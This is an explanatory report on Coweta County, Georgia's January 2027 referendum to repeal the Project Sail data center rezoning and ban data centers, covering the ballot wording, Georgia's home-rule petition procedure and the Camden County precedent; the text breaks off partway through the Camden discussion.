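# The January 2027 vote on Project Sail and a data center ban in Coweta County, Georgia

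## The county, the project and how the vote came about

On 12 January 2027, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide in a single yes-or-no question whether to repeal the rezoning that allows Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus, and ban data centers and cryptocurrency mining in every county zoning district. The county's Board of Commissioners approved the rezoning by three votes to two in April 2026. Opponents then gathered more than 11,000 signatures to force an election. Hansen (2026) noted in *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* that no Georgia voters had previously had such a direct say over data center policy.

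### Coweta County

Coweta County lies southwest of Atlanta, east of the Chattahoochee River, and its county seat is Newnan. More than 160,000 people live there, about five times as many as in the 1950s, according to DeSmog's investigation *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia*. The Project Sail site is in the west of the county, in an area that is still woods, farms and houses along back roads, near the old textile villages of Arnco and Sargent.

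Five elected commissioners govern the county and decide how owners may use land outside city limits. At the time of the Project Sail vote, four of the five were Republicans, which fits the electorate. In 2025, both Republican incumbents on the Public Service Commission, the state body that regulates electric utilities, won almost 60% of the Coweta vote but lost statewide, according to *2025 Election Results Across Coweta County* (2025) in The Citizen, the local newspaper. In 2026, the county again voted overwhelmingly Republican while Democrats swept Georgia's constitutional offices, according to White-Stevens (2026) in *Fayette Goes Blue Leading Georgia in Voter Turnout as Coweta Republicans Celebrate*. The data center dispute has not followed party lines, though. The board's only Democrat made the motion to approve Project Sail, and the four Republicans split evenly over it.

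### Data centers and zoning

A data center is a building that houses servers, computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. A data center campus is a group of these buildings on one site, with their own power and cooling equipment. Servers run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a campus needs a very large power supply and a way to remove the heat.

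Artificial intelligence has increased demand for these sites. Companies train AI models on many thousands of specialized chips and need more to answer users' requests. The chips draw far more power than ordinary server processors, so developers look for large tracts close to power plants or high-voltage lines. Many have found them around Atlanta. In early 2026, Atlanta was the only major market with more data center space under construction than in operation, according to *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus*, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's account of the April vote. By November, Hansen wrote, metro Atlanta led the country in data center construction.

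Counties control where data centers go mainly through zoning. A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. Coweta's Rural Conservation district is for farmland, woods and scattered housing, while its Industrial district allows data centers. A rezoning moves land from one district to another, which changes what the owner may build there. The owner still has to get permits and meet any conditions the Board attaches.

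The county also has a comprehensive plan, a long-range guide to where each kind of development should go. The current one covers 2021 to 2041 and marks the Project Sail site for rural use. That designation later became the main stated reason for voting against the project.

### Project Sail

The site is a wooded tract near Welcome to Sargent Road and Wagers Mill Road, about six miles northwest of Newnan and roughly 45 miles from downtown Atlanta. It adjoins Plant Yates, a power station that Georgia Power, the state's main electricity provider, has run since the 1950s. Power lines from the plant already cross the tract. An executive at Prologis, the real estate company behind the project, told the AJC that the plant was one reason the company wanted this land.

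Published figures for the project differ, mostly because the plan changed. The December 2024 application proposed 13 buildings totaling 4.9 million square feet. In April 2026 the Board approved nine buildings with up to 4.3 million square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Prologis wins approval for massive Georgia data center campus*. That is nearly three times the floor space of Lenox Square, a large Atlanta mall. The older figure still appeared in a newspaper photo caption in November 2026. Prologis says it would build on less than 20% of the land and leave the rest as buffer and green space.

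Most reports of the April vote put the tract at 829 acres, or about 1.3 square miles. Steve Swope, a leader of the opposition, gives 832 acres in a letter to a local newspaper, Swope (2026), *Letter to the Editor*.

The $17 billion cost and the power demand of about 900 megawatts (MW) both come from the first filing. News reports repeated these figures in April 2026, although the planned floor space had shrunk by about an eighth by then. 900 MW is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor and, according to DeSmog, enough generating capacity for about 700,000 Georgia homes.

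The zoning application puts the project's cost at $17 billion, the figure in most headlines, but an economic analysis that Prologis commissioned assumes $112 billion of investment over 21 years. DeSmog asked about the gap and could not establish the reason for it. It may be partly because the larger sum includes computing equipment, which owners replace every few years, while Atlas gave the smaller one as the cost of building the campus. The $17 billion is best read as a developer's early estimate.

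Atlas Development, a small firm from neighboring Carroll County, owns the land for Project Sail and filed the rezoning application. It specializes in acquiring land, getting it rezoned and arranging utilities before construction. DeSmog checked two industry databases and found no data center that Atlas had completed. Prologis, based in San Francisco, has the site under contract and plans to develop the campus. It is the world's largest industrial real estate investment trust, a type of company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders. It became known for warehouses and has moved into data centers more recently. Its largest data center under construction, a 600 MW project in Hutto, Texas, was about half finished in the spring of 2026.

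### From the first filing to the new ordinance

Prologis joined the project in September 2024, and a consultant for Atlas began meeting county officials and Georgia Power staff the following month. Residents learned of the project on 31 December 2024, when Atlas's application appeared online. The proposal was in Atlas's name alone, and the only sign of a larger partner was a Prologis logo on a drawing of the campus.

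The opposition organized quickly. On 6 January 2025 residents packed Sargent Baptist Church, next door to the site, to compare what they had learned about large data centers elsewhere. Some of them soon founded Citizens for Rural Coweta, which has led the campaign since then and later became a political action committee. Many of its supporters say they accept that data centers are necessary but object to this location. They would prefer land that is already industrial.

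The dispute intensified in mid-April 2025, when the Board voted 3-2 to rezone land for Project Peach, a data center that the Dallas company CyrusOne wanted to build at Palmetto, about 15 miles northeast of the Project Sail site. The mayor of Palmetto opposed it. Hundreds of people who lived near the Project Sail tract were alarmed at how easily the Project Peach application had gone through and wrote to the commissioners to demand stricter limits.

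On 6 May 2025 the Board responded with a moratorium on data center rezonings and permits. The vote was unanimous and the moratorium was to last 180 days, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025). Douglas County was the only other metro Atlanta government that had done the same. Project Sail was the main project the moratorium held up. About two weeks later Prologis first made its role public, in an opinion piece by one of its vice presidents in the Newnan Times-Herald.

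By then, data center projects were facing opposition across the United States. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. It included Project Sail among its prominent examples.

The Board used the moratorium to write the county's first ordinance on data centers. Residents and the developers' representatives pressed for changes to the draft. The commissioners were due to vote on 19 August, but the chairman, Bill McKenzie, cited the volume of public feedback and moved to continue the hearing. A special meeting followed at the county fairgrounds on 11 September, and staff kept revising the draft through the fall. On 16 December 2025, in front of more than 150 people, the Board adopted the ordinance 4-1, with McKenzie voting against it.

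That vote ended the moratorium, about six weeks after its original 180 days would have run out. Atlas's application could now go to a hearing. The law required the two companies to hold an information session before the Board could take up the rezoning, and they held it at Newnan High School on 28 January 2026.

### The vote of 7 April 2026

The hearing came 15 months after the project became public. Opponents wore red shirts and supporters wore blue. A resident, Melanie Tomlinson, presented 7,820 signatures from people in the county asking the Board to deny the application. The signatures had no legal force, and none counted toward the binding petition for which the campaign later gathered names.

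JC Witt, the Prologis executive who presented the plan, called it "a generational opportunity for the county" and promised unprecedented local tax revenue. The company estimated that revenue at about $100 million a year once the campus was complete. The AJC observed that most of the residents who spoke in favor worked in construction, development or real estate and expected the project to bring work to local firms. Opponents raised concerns about how close the site was to homes, churches and an elementary school, and about traffic, property values and exhaust from backup generators. Jacqueline Lassetter, who grew up beside Plant Yates, warned of "an industrial island in a sea of nonindustrial land."

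McKenzie made the first motion, which was to deny the rezoning. He said it did not meet the county's comprehensive plan or its standards of review. The county's planning staff had also found that the proposal did not fit the plan, though The Real Deal pointed out that the plan predates the data center boom. Commissioner Bob Blackburn seconded the motion, but no third commissioner supported it, and it failed.

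Commissioner Al Smith, the Board's one Democrat, then moved to approve. He called the project a "no-brainer" and said, "I will stake my political career on it." Jeff Fisher seconded the motion, arguing that data centers drive innovation and that more were coming anyway. John Reidelbach, the remaining commissioner, called the decision one of the hardest of his time on the Board, said he had visited data centers and spoken with experts, and voted yes. The majority also cited the site's power infrastructure and industrial history, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Commissioners Approve Project Sail Data Center in 3–2 Vote*.

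The approval rezoned the tract from Rural Conservation to Industrial, with conditions that limit the number and size of the buildings and require traffic improvements. The Board also wanted a plan to dismantle the campus and restore the land if it stands idle for more than a year. Prologis said it was open to the idea but needed clearer specifics.

### What became of the commissioners

Smith and Reidelbach are not up for re-election until 2028, because commissioners serve four-year terms and both men won their seats in November 2024. Smith ran unopposed in District 5 and received 9,644 votes, according to Branch Politics' online voter guide *Coweta County Commissioner, District 5*. Reidelbach won District 4 with 65.9% of the vote, according to Branch Politics' *Coweta County Commissioner, District 4*.

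McKenzie and Blackburn, who had both voted no, did have seats up for election. McKenzie was unopposed in the Republican primary for District 2, according to Branch Politics' *Bill McKenzie*. Blackburn was not among the candidates in District 3, so his seat will pass to someone new. State legislators Bonner, Smith and colleagues sponsored *House Resolution 2043*, which commended him for his nearly 14 years as a commissioner.

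The race to succeed him came closer than any other to a test of opinion on data centers. Three Republicans ran in the May primary. The Citizen's *Coweta County's Live Election Results* (2026) lists Dakota Caldwell, an accountant, with 38% of the vote and Tim Ryan, a former teacher and one of the loudest critics of Project Sail, with 32%. Caldwell won the June runoff with 56%, by 2,126 votes to 1,660, and then faced the Democrat Render Godfrey, a pastor, in November.

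Ryan's defeat does not show that the county supports data centers. Fewer than 4,000 people voted, all in one of the county's five districts. The Citizen's *How Coweta Voted* acknowledged that months of news coverage about complaints over Ryan's work in schools also hung over the campaign. He still won two of the six precincts.

### From the rezoning to the petition

On the night of the April vote, Citizens for Rural Coweta, which had by then raised more than $25,000, said its attorney would look at the next steps. The group chose a home-rule petition, a procedure in Georgia's constitution that lets voters force an election to amend or repeal a county ordinance, resolution or regulation. Volunteers spent the summer collecting signatures in parking lots, on sidewalks and at local events.

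Meanwhile the Board grew warier of data centers. In late August it unanimously denied a rezoning for another one, Project Oak, as White-Stevens (2026) reported in *Fisher Explains Vote Against Project Oak Data Center*. Fisher, who had seconded the motion for Project Sail less than five months earlier, voted no. Swope says the commissioners have since adopted a "self-imposed pause" on data centers. None of this changed the April decision, and the Project Sail land stayed zoned Industrial.

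The organizers filed their petition on 16 October. At the midterm elections less than three weeks later, data centers did badly in ballot measures around the country, though Georgia had no such measure. Georgians also elected a governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned on pausing data center development. On 23 November the county's probate judge, Carrie B. Markham, declared the Coweta petition valid and set the election for 12 January. She dismissed an objection from Atlas in a separate order, according to *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* (White-Stevens, 2026).

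Neither Atlas nor Prologis answered Hansen's request for comment on the election. The Board of Commissioners said it was assessing the implications and expected "legal questions and challenges" among those involved.

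## What the ballot asks and what each answer would change

Judge Markham's 23 November order sets the wording of the ballot question, which The Atlanta Focal's *Coweta County Voters to Decide $17 Billion Data Center's Fate* (2026) printed in full. A yes vote would make two changes at once.

One proposal would repeal the Board's approval of the Project Sail rezoning (county file "REZONE 24-019"). The other would amend Appendix A of the county code, which contains the zoning rules. The amendment would "delete data centers and data center campuses as permitted and conditional uses" from every district. It would also ban both kinds of facility, along with cryptocurrency data centers and cryptocurrency mining operations, wherever the county's zoning applies.

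Voters give one answer to a sentence containing both changes. Nobody can vote for the repeal and against the ban, so any report of two separate votes is wrong. Reports that mention only one of the changes are incomplete. For example, WSB Radio's *Special election set for voters to decide* (2026) reported that a yes vote would remove the data center provisions from the zoning rules but left out the repeal.

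The phrase "permitted and conditional uses" covers the two ways a zoning district can allow a use. An owner can build a permitted use without asking the Board to approve it, though construction still needs the ordinary permits. A conditional use is allowed only if the owner meets conditions set by the ordinance or the Board. Coweta's data center rules appear to use both. *Notes from Chris M* (Chris M, 2026), a set of suggestions for local officials writing data center rules, describes a draft of the county's ordinance that required a conditional use permit for data centers in light industrial districts but not in industrial ones. If the final version kept this arrangement, an owner of Industrial land can build a data center without a further zoning vote, and the amendment has to delete both kinds of use to remove every way to build one.

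The repeal would return the Project Sail site to Rural Conservation, according to *Swope Corrects Coweta Data Center Referendum Misinformation* (Swope, 2026), published in The Citizen. The ban would stop a data center there even if the land stayed Industrial. Either change would be enough to block the campus, even if a court struck down the other, unless Atlas or Prologis has a vested right, meaning a legal right to continue under the old rules after the rules change.

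### What the ban would cover

The ballot question names four kinds of facility but does not define them. Georgia's constitution requires a home-rule petition to include the exact language of the proposed change, so a court would look for definitions in the petition and in the county code. Zoneomics' *Definitions of Terms*, an online copy of the county's zoning definitions, has no entry for data centers or cryptocurrency, though the copy may predate the December 2025 ordinance. Under those definitions, a word that the code does not define has its ordinary dictionary meaning, which is enough for most cases but not all.

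A yes vote would ban data centers in every zoning district, including, White-Stevens reported, areas already zoned for industrial use. This is the biggest difference between the ballot question and the campaign's original complaint, which was about the location of one campus.

The ban would just as clearly cover a commercial cryptocurrency mine, because the question names it. These mines run many computers that compete to add entries to a digital currency's records in return for new coins. The question would prohibit mines but would not delete them from the lists of allowed uses, as it would data centers, perhaps because the code does not list mines now. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a resident with a few mining machines in a garage, since the question sets no minimum size for "operations".

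It is harder to tell whether the ban would cover a company's own server room. Hospitals, banks and factories often keep servers on their premises, and someone reading the ban literally could call such a room a data center. But the county's general definitions recognize accessory uses, such as a detached garage or a toolshed, which are on the same lot as the main use and customarily subordinate to it. By that reasoning, a hospital's server room would be an accessory use, and the property would still be classed as a hospital. The ballot question also supports this reading, because it refers to permitted and conditional uses but not accessory ones.

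The ballot question has no exemption for small or private facilities, though other governments have written one. Toombs County's *Cryptocurrency, Data Mining, and Data Center Ordinance* (2026), a draft from another part of Georgia, defines a data center by what most of the facility is used for, and defines cryptocurrency data centers separately. Groton, Connecticut, banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. Either approach would protect an ordinary server room. Such a room is probably safe in Coweta anyway, but a company that wanted to put a large computing hall next to its warehouse could expect a dispute.

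The ban would not cover land inside Newnan or any other city with its own zoning, because the county's zoning districts cover only the unincorporated county. Swope's statement that a yes vote would prohibit data centers "throughout the County" is therefore too broad. Some cities' rules may already be strict. In Haralson, a small city in Coweta County, the *General Provisions* of the zoning ordinance prohibit any use that the ordinance does not list. The 12 January election is open to voters across the county, including city residents.

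The ban would also stop applying to any land that a city annexes, because Georgia cities take over the zoning of land they annex. A developer could therefore ask a city to annex a site and allow a data center there. *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of local pauses on data centers, includes a case that shows this possibility. Public opposition to large projects, including the Forsyth Technology Campus, led Monroe County to adopt a moratorium in December 2025. The site of that campus is now part of the City of Forsyth, but the inventory doesn't say why it was annexed, so the annexation may have had nothing to do with the moratorium.

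State law limits annexation. A county can object to an annexation that would bring a burdensome change in land use, and the dispute then goes to arbitration. A city can generally annex only land next to its boundary. The Project Sail tract is about six miles from Newnan, so it is an unlikely candidate for annexation.

### Project Peach

Project Peach, CyrusOne's planned campus near Palmetto, is the hardest case because the Board has already approved it. The campus would have eight buildings with more than two million square feet, built in phases over about ten years, according to WABE's *Palmetto residents unclear on Project Peach*. *Georgia Moratoria* puts the project at about $1 billion and 320 acres. The site is less than a mile from downtown Palmetto but in the unincorporated county, so county zoning applies.

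The ballot question would repeal only REZONE 24-019, so it would not undo the separate rezoning for Project Peach. In April 2025 the Board moved Project Peach's land from Rural Conservation to a light industrial district and attached about 21 requirements, including payments, traffic work and stormwater controls.

A yes vote on the ban, by contrast, would remove data centers from the uses allowed in every district, including light industrial. CyrusOne's land would keep its zoning but lose the use CyrusOne wanted the zoning for. Read literally, the ban would therefore stop Project Peach unless CyrusOne has a vested right to continue.

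The ballot question does not expressly protect data centers that the Board has approved but that are still unfinished. CyrusOne's position would therefore depend on general Georgia law and on how far the project had progressed. The county code does expressly protect some older uses. For example, owners whose lots already had mobile homes when the ordinance took effect may keep them as "nonconforming uses". A similar doubt arose in May 2025, when WABE reported that it was unclear whether the county's moratorium affected Project Peach.

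Annexation could matter more here than at the Project Sail site, since the campus could border Palmetto. But Palmetto's mayor opposed the rezoning, and council member Jess Wilbanks complained that the city had no say in it. Unless the city's leaders change their minds, Palmetto is unlikely to save the project by annexing the land.

### Regulation, moratoriums and bans

Coweta's December 2025 ordinance already allows data centers that follow certain rules, including a 300-foot buffer. Staff kept that distance because most commissioners did not want to change it further, according to WSB Radio's *Coweta County approves new data center guidelines after months of debate*. The draft that Chris M described also required public meetings and closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly. He doubted the cooling rule because the technology could change and the draft did not define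 the systems. The Board reviewed Project Sail under the new ordinance and approved the large campus despite its strict rules, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center*.

A moratorium stops approvals for a time, usually so a government can write or revise its rules. AI Now Institute, a research organization that favors such pauses, recommends at least 180 days and cites Coweta's 2025 moratorium as a strong example. *Georgia Moratoria* lists a 12-month moratorium in Thomas County, one in Polk County that began at 60 days, and one in Decatur County with no end date. An indefinite moratorium can have much the same practical effect as a ban, but it leaves the zoning rules unchanged.

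A zoning ban changes those rules and stays in force until someone repeals it. Fayetteville, in neighboring Fayette County, adopted a 90-day moratorium on 29 January 2026 and by 5 March had an ordinance that prohibits new data centers in every zoning district. Coweta's ban would do the same within the county's own zoning area, but voters rather than elected officials would adopt it.

On 5 May 2026, Bulloch County's commissioners extended a moratorium to the end of the year and then voted separately, 5-0, to begin the process of banning data centers, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026). One speaker at the hearing, Frank Davis, supported the longer moratorium so that the county could study the subject, but did not call for a ban. Coweta's ballot has no option for voters who share his view.

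### The county's present pause

Coweta seems to have a new pause, separate from the 2025 moratorium, but its terms are hard to determine. BTW Media, a technology news site, reported that the county introduced it in May 2026, after developers proposed four more data centers in the weeks after the Project Sail approval. *Georgia Moratoria* lists only the 2025 moratorium for Coweta, which is consistent with that report because its coverage ends in April 2026.

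The May date is somewhat uncertain, because BTW Media also wrote that Atlas had not disclosed how much power the campus would need, although Atlas's first filing gave a figure of about 900 MW. BTW Media did not give the length of the pause. If the Board chose 180 days again, the pause would have ended in November, but Swope still called it current on 7 December. The Board may have extended it or made it longer to begin with, or commissioners may be informally declining to take up new projects, which would fit Swope's description of the pause as "self-imposed".

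Whatever its form, the pause has not prevented every decision, since the Board still voted on Project Oak in August. It also does not affect Project Sail, which the Board had already approved. This weakens Swope's argument that a yes vote would "extend the pause they are already in now". The pause holds back new proposals, while a yes vote would also cancel Project Sail's approval. The ban would last until the code was changed, whereas a pause with a fixed term ends if the Board does nothing.

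### What a no vote would leave in place

If the question fails, the Project Sail land stays zoned Industrial, subject to the April approval's conditions, of which *Georgia Moratoria* counts 17. The developer would still have to secure power, water and construction approvals before building, as BTW Media pointed out.

The rezoning also faces a court challenge that the election would not decide. On 5 May 2026, a group of residents sued the county and Atlas in Coweta County Superior Court, asking a judge to void the rezoning. They allege that commissioners violated zoning procedures and ignored environmental concerns, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Sue to Block Project Sail Data Center* (2026). The residents could still pursue the case after a no vote. A yes vote would give them most of what they seek if it survived in court.

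For the rest of the county, a no vote keeps the December 2025 ordinance and any pause in force. Swope wrote that after a no vote "any number of data centers can be built" on almost any land that is zoned Industrial or that the Board rezones to Industrial. He is right that the ordinance has no reported countywide limit on the number of data centers, and that land already zoned Industrial is the most exposed if data centers are a permitted use there. But a developer with rural land would still need three votes on the Board, and the refusal of Project Oak shows that those votes are not guaranteed. New applications may also have to wait for the pause to end.

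After a no vote, commissioners could still lengthen the pause, tighten the ordinance or adopt their own data center ban. Opponents could also try another petition, although the constitution allows a referendum on such a change no more than once a year.

### How long a yes vote would last

Swope wrote his letter partly to correct what he called a belief in the press and on social media that a yes vote would ban data centers forever. He is right about the law, because the ban would be part of the county's zoning code, which can be amended. But the ballot question has no end date, so the ban could last for decades if nobody changed it.

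How soon the Board could change it is less certain. Article IX, Section II, Paragraph I(b) of Georgia's constitution has a 12-month rule, but the rule was written mainly with another kind of law in mind. The paragraph sets out two procedures:

- In item (1), county commissioners can amend or repeal local acts, which are laws that the state legislature passes for a particular county. They have to adopt the change at two consecutive regular meetings.
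- In item (2), voters can use a home-rule petition to amend or repeal local acts and also county ordinances, resolutions and regulations.

The 12-month rule in item (1) bars any amendment "hereunder" from changing or repealing an amendment that voters adopted under item (2) until at least 12 months after the referendum.

On a broad reading, the rule protects anything voters adopt by petition. Item (2) covers ordinances, so the Board could not put data centers back into the zoning code before 12 January 2028. This reading fits the rule's apparent purpose, since a referendum would have little effect if commissioners could reverse it at their next meeting.

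The narrow reading is closer to the wording. "Hereunder" refers to the procedure in item (1), which is for local acts. Commissioners amend ordinary ordinances under the general lawmaking power in Paragraph I(a), which has no such waiting period. On this reading, the Board could begin to reverse the ban as soon as it had given public notice and held the hearing that state zoning law requires.

The rule protects an "amendment" that voters adopt, but the first change on the Coweta ballot is a repeal of the rezoning. A court might treat the two alike, but the text protects the ban more clearly than the return of the land to Rural Conservation. A yes vote might bind commissioners for 12 months, but it would not bind them for longer.

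To bring Project Sail back, the Board would have to allow data centers in the code again and rezone the tract a second time, while still facing the planning staff's objections and the opposition. Smith and Reidelbach, who both voted for the project, would still be in office after a full 12-month wait. It is unclear whether they would vote to overturn a referendum result shortly before seeking re-election.

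### Two decisions in one answer

The question is simple for voters who want both changes or neither, but hard for those who want only one, and there are good reasons to want only one.

A voter might want the repeal without the ban because they think Project Sail is in the wrong place but would accept a data center in an existing industrial park. Many supporters of the opposition campaign have described their view in roughly these terms. Probably fewer voters want the ban without the repeal. A voter who accepts industry next to Plant Yates, but would prefer a factory or warehouse there to a data center, might keep the Industrial zoning and ban data centers.

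An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 people vote and divide as follows:

| What the voter wants | Voters | Repeal the rezoning? | Ban data centers? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Repeal and ban | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeal only | 25 | Yes | No |
| Ban only | 10 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 30 | No | No |

If the repeal and the ban were separate questions, the repeal would win by 60 votes to 40, with support from the 35 people who want both changes and the 25 who want only the repeal. The ban would lose 45 to 55. Project Sail would lose its zoning, but data centers would still be possible elsewhere in the unincorporated county.

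On the joint question, 35 people are certain to vote yes and 30 are certain to vote no. The other 35 each want one change and not the other, so they have to decide which matters more to them. The constitution requires more than half of the votes cast, or 51 here, so the question passes if at least 16 of those 35 vote yes. The ban then takes effect even though 55 of the 100 voters oppose it. If fewer than 16 vote yes, the question fails and the rezoning survives even though 60 voters want to repeal it.

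The numbers are made up, and the real divisions in Coweta could be quite different. If nearly everyone who opposes Project Sail also wants a countywide ban, combining the questions changes little. No published poll has measured the two opinions separately, and the vote on 12 January will not either. A large yes vote would show that people preferred the package to the present rules, but it could include thousands who dislike the ban but voted yes to stop Project Sail.

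*Coweta's Data Center Ballot Needs Two Explanations, Even With One Question* (2026), a letter to the editor published in The Citizen on 7 December, criticizes the measure as "two substantial policy choices joined into one yes-or-no question." Its writer argues that anyone who wants an informed vote should begin by explaining both parts plainly. The writer also notes that the controversy began over whether a particular tract of land was the right location for a large campus; the ballot goes well beyond that dispute.

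Swope's letter is the nearest thing to a reply from the petitioners, though it ran in the same newspaper on the same day and so was not a direct answer. He presented the measure as "one question about data centers" and listed both effects of a yes vote. His warning about what could follow a no vote also suggests why opponents of one campus might want a wider measure. If voters repealed only the Project Sail rezoning, the ordinance that allows data centers would remain, and residents could face the same fight over another site. BTW Media reported four proposals after the April approval, which makes that concern reasonable.

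But this argument for a ban does not explain why voters should be unable to judge the ban separately. Swope's point about duration is more useful to voters who want only the repeal. They have less to lose by voting yes if the Board can later reopen industrial land to data centers. But they would be relying on a future Board to do that, and the ban would stay in the code until it did.

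## How voters forced the election

Residents put the question on the ballot with a home-rule petition under Article IX, Section II, Paragraph I(b)(2) of Georgia's constitution, and the Board of Commissioners had no power to keep it off. Voters ratified the first version of that paragraph in 1966, but few people used it until residents of two coastal counties, Camden and McIntosh, used it against their own commissioners. Both counties argued that the procedure did not cover the decision in dispute, and both lost in the Georgia Supreme Court. Without those rulings, the Coweta petition would have been much less likely to reach a vote.

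### The procedure

The rules are in one long paragraph, which Justice McMillian (2023) reprinted in full in *Camden County v. Sweatt*. Home rule means a local government can make its own rules without asking the state legislature. Subparagraph (a) gives this power to county commissioners, who can adopt "clearly reasonable" ordinances, resolutions and regulations about county affairs. Subparagraph (b)(2) contains the petition procedure, the voters' check on the commissioners.

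The text mentions only amendments and repeals, so voters apparently cannot use a petition to write a free-standing law. This is a small restriction in zoning, because the county code already lists what owners may build and voters can create a ban by amending that list.

Subparagraph (c) puts eight subjects out of reach:

- elected county offices
- the makeup and pay of the county's governing authority
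- crimes
- new forms of taxation
- wider regulation of businesses that the Public Service Commission regulates
- eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use
- courts
- public schools

Zoning is not on the list, which later helped decide the McIntosh case. An amendment is also invalid if it conflicts with the constitution or if a statewide law already covers the matter.

The number of signatures depends on the county's population:

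| County population | Share of registered voters who must sign |
|---|---:|
| 5,000 or less | 25% |
| More than 5,000, up to 50,000 | 20% |
| More than 50,000 | 10% |

The percentage is based on everyone registered for the last general election, whether or not they voted. Coweta is in the 10% group. Under the 20% rule, its organizers would have needed almost 22,000 valid signatures.

The petition must contain the exact language of the change, so organizers have to settle the wording before collecting signatures. Nothing in the paragraph allows the Board or the judge to rewrite a valid proposal or split it into two questions, which helps explain how Coweta's combined question reached the ballot intact.

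The petition goes to the county's probate judge, whose court mostly handles wills and estates. The judge has 60 days to decide whether it is valid. If it is valid, the judge must call an election ("it shall be his duty"), even if the proposal seems unwise. If it is invalid, the judge must publish detailed reasons in the county's official newspaper.

The judge also sets the date, publishes a notice once a week for the three weeks before the vote, conducts the election and certifies the result. The county pays for the election. The paragraph sets no minimum turnout.

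If the home-rule measure passes in January, it "shall become of full force and effect," unlike an advisory vote, which would leave the decision with officials. The three commissioners who voted for Project Sail keep their seats whatever the result, because the election is not a recall. The home-rule paragraph could not be used to remove them because it excludes elected offices.

Petitioners, rather than county officials, put the question to Coweta voters. They chose the proposal, and their filing date started a timetable that the Board could not stop by itself. When a county asks voters to approve a local sales tax, by contrast, the government chooses both the proposal and the timing.

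### The signatures

Coweta's petitioners needed 10,971 valid signatures, White-Stevens reported. If officials rounded the 10% requirement up to the next whole person, the county had between 109,701 and 109,710 registered voters at the last general election. A threshold of 10,197, which would imply an electorate of about 102,000, looks like an error for 10,971 with the digits out of order.

By Friday, 20 November, election officials had reviewed 11,551 signatures and certified 11,065 of them, or about 96%. That was 94 more than the petition needed. Judge Markham declared the petition valid the following Monday, although officials still had signatures to review.

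The petition had 94 more certified signatures than it needed, a margin of under 1% of the requirement, but it was safer than that suggests because the unreviewed signatures could only add to the total. If someone had disqualified 95 of the certified names, officials would have had a reason to review the remaining sheets.

If organizers handed in 14,820 signatures, a total that has not been confirmed, officials left 3,269 on those sheets unreviewed. Had officials accepted those at the same rate as the others, the petition would have had about 14,200 valid signatures, and a challenger would have had to disqualify more than 3,000.

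More than a year of organizing and the earlier non-binding petition against the rezoning probably helped the campaign find signers. Hansen said that other Georgia communities could copy the procedure as a last resort, but that the signature requirement makes it hard to use.

### The dates

The constitution counts every deadline from the day organizers file the petition, which in Coweta was 16 October 2026.

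| Step | What the constitution allows | What happened in Coweta |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rules on the petition | Within 60 days, so by 15 December | 23 November, day 38 |
| Judge calls the election | Day 10 to day 60, so 26 October to 15 December | 23 November, day 38 |
| Election takes place | Day 60 to day 90, so 15 December to 14 January | 12 January, day 88 |

Markham met each deadline. She had few dates to choose from, because the permitted window ran from mid-December to mid-January. She chose 12 January, the last Tuesday in the window, which keeps the vote and most of early voting clear of Christmas.

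The filing date also kept the question off the midterm ballot on 3 November. Organizers would have had to file between 5 August and 4 September, when volunteers were still collecting signatures. Voters will instead decide the question in a special election. Turnout is usually lower in special elections than in midterms, so the result will depend heavily on which side gets its supporters to the polls.

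### Atlas's objection

Atlas Development filed its objection with the probate court on 23 October, a week after the petition. According to White-Stevens, Markham's order dismissing the objection relied on the Georgia Supreme Court's 2023 decision in the Camden case, under which nobody has legal standing to object to a home-rule petition in probate court.

Camden County had tried the same thing. McMillian found that the home-rule paragraph does not provide for "a county, or any other party" to file an objection there. The court treated the petition as voters' use of a power that the constitution gives them directly, not as an ordinary lawsuit, in which someone claims a violation of a private right and the other side gets to answer. There is no defendant, and the judge checks whether the petition meets the requirements.

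Georgia's election law would not have helped Atlas much either, because it lets an aggrieved voter contest the result of a ballot question, and Atlas is a company, not a voter.

In her dismissal, Markham ruled only on who could object in her court, not on whether Atlas was right about the petition. Opponents of a petition can still sue in superior court, Georgia's main trial court, as Camden and McIntosh counties both did. Ellington (2025), in *Bailey v. McIntosh County*, confirmed that a county has standing to bring that kind of case. A developer's standing may raise different issues, but the probate order does not stop Atlas from suing.

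### Camden County's spaceport

Camden County, on the coast at the Florida border, began planning a commercial rocket launch site in 2015. Its commissioners signed an agreement with Union Carbide, a chemical company, that gave the county an option to buy land for the project, and they extended it several times. The 4,000 acres had been used to make insecticides, chemicals and flares, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

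Opponents filed a petition on 14 December 2021. They had spent roughly two years collecting about 4,000 signatures, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The matter was urgent because the county could complete the purchase at any time. Two petitioners went to superior court the same day and won a temporary order against the sale, but a judge later declined to extend it.

The ballot question was whether to repeal the resolutions "authorizing the Option Contract with Union Carbide Corporation" and the county's right to buy the land. The county objected in probate court that some signatures were duplicated or inconsistent, and that the petition did not have enough without them. Judge Robert Sweatt dismissed the objection on 8 February 2022 because the law did not allow for such a challenge. He called the election for 8 March, 84 days after the petition was filed.

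The county then sued Sweatt. It asked the superior court for a writ of prohibition, an order that stops a judge from acting outside his authority, and for a declaration that the election was invalid. The court refused four days before the vote.

About 72% of voters rejected the land purchase, according to The Current GA's *Ga. Supreme Court upholds public vote to veto spaceport* (2023). County officials dismissed the result because turnout was only 17%. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, pointed out that low turnout was normal for a single-issue election in Camden, where only 7% had voted on a local sales tax in 2019.

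The county took its case to the Georgia Supreme Court, arguing that voters could use the petition only against local acts, which the state legislature passes. The argument had some basis in the text, because subparagraph (b) first allows a county to change "the local acts applicable to its governing authority" and only then describes the two procedures.

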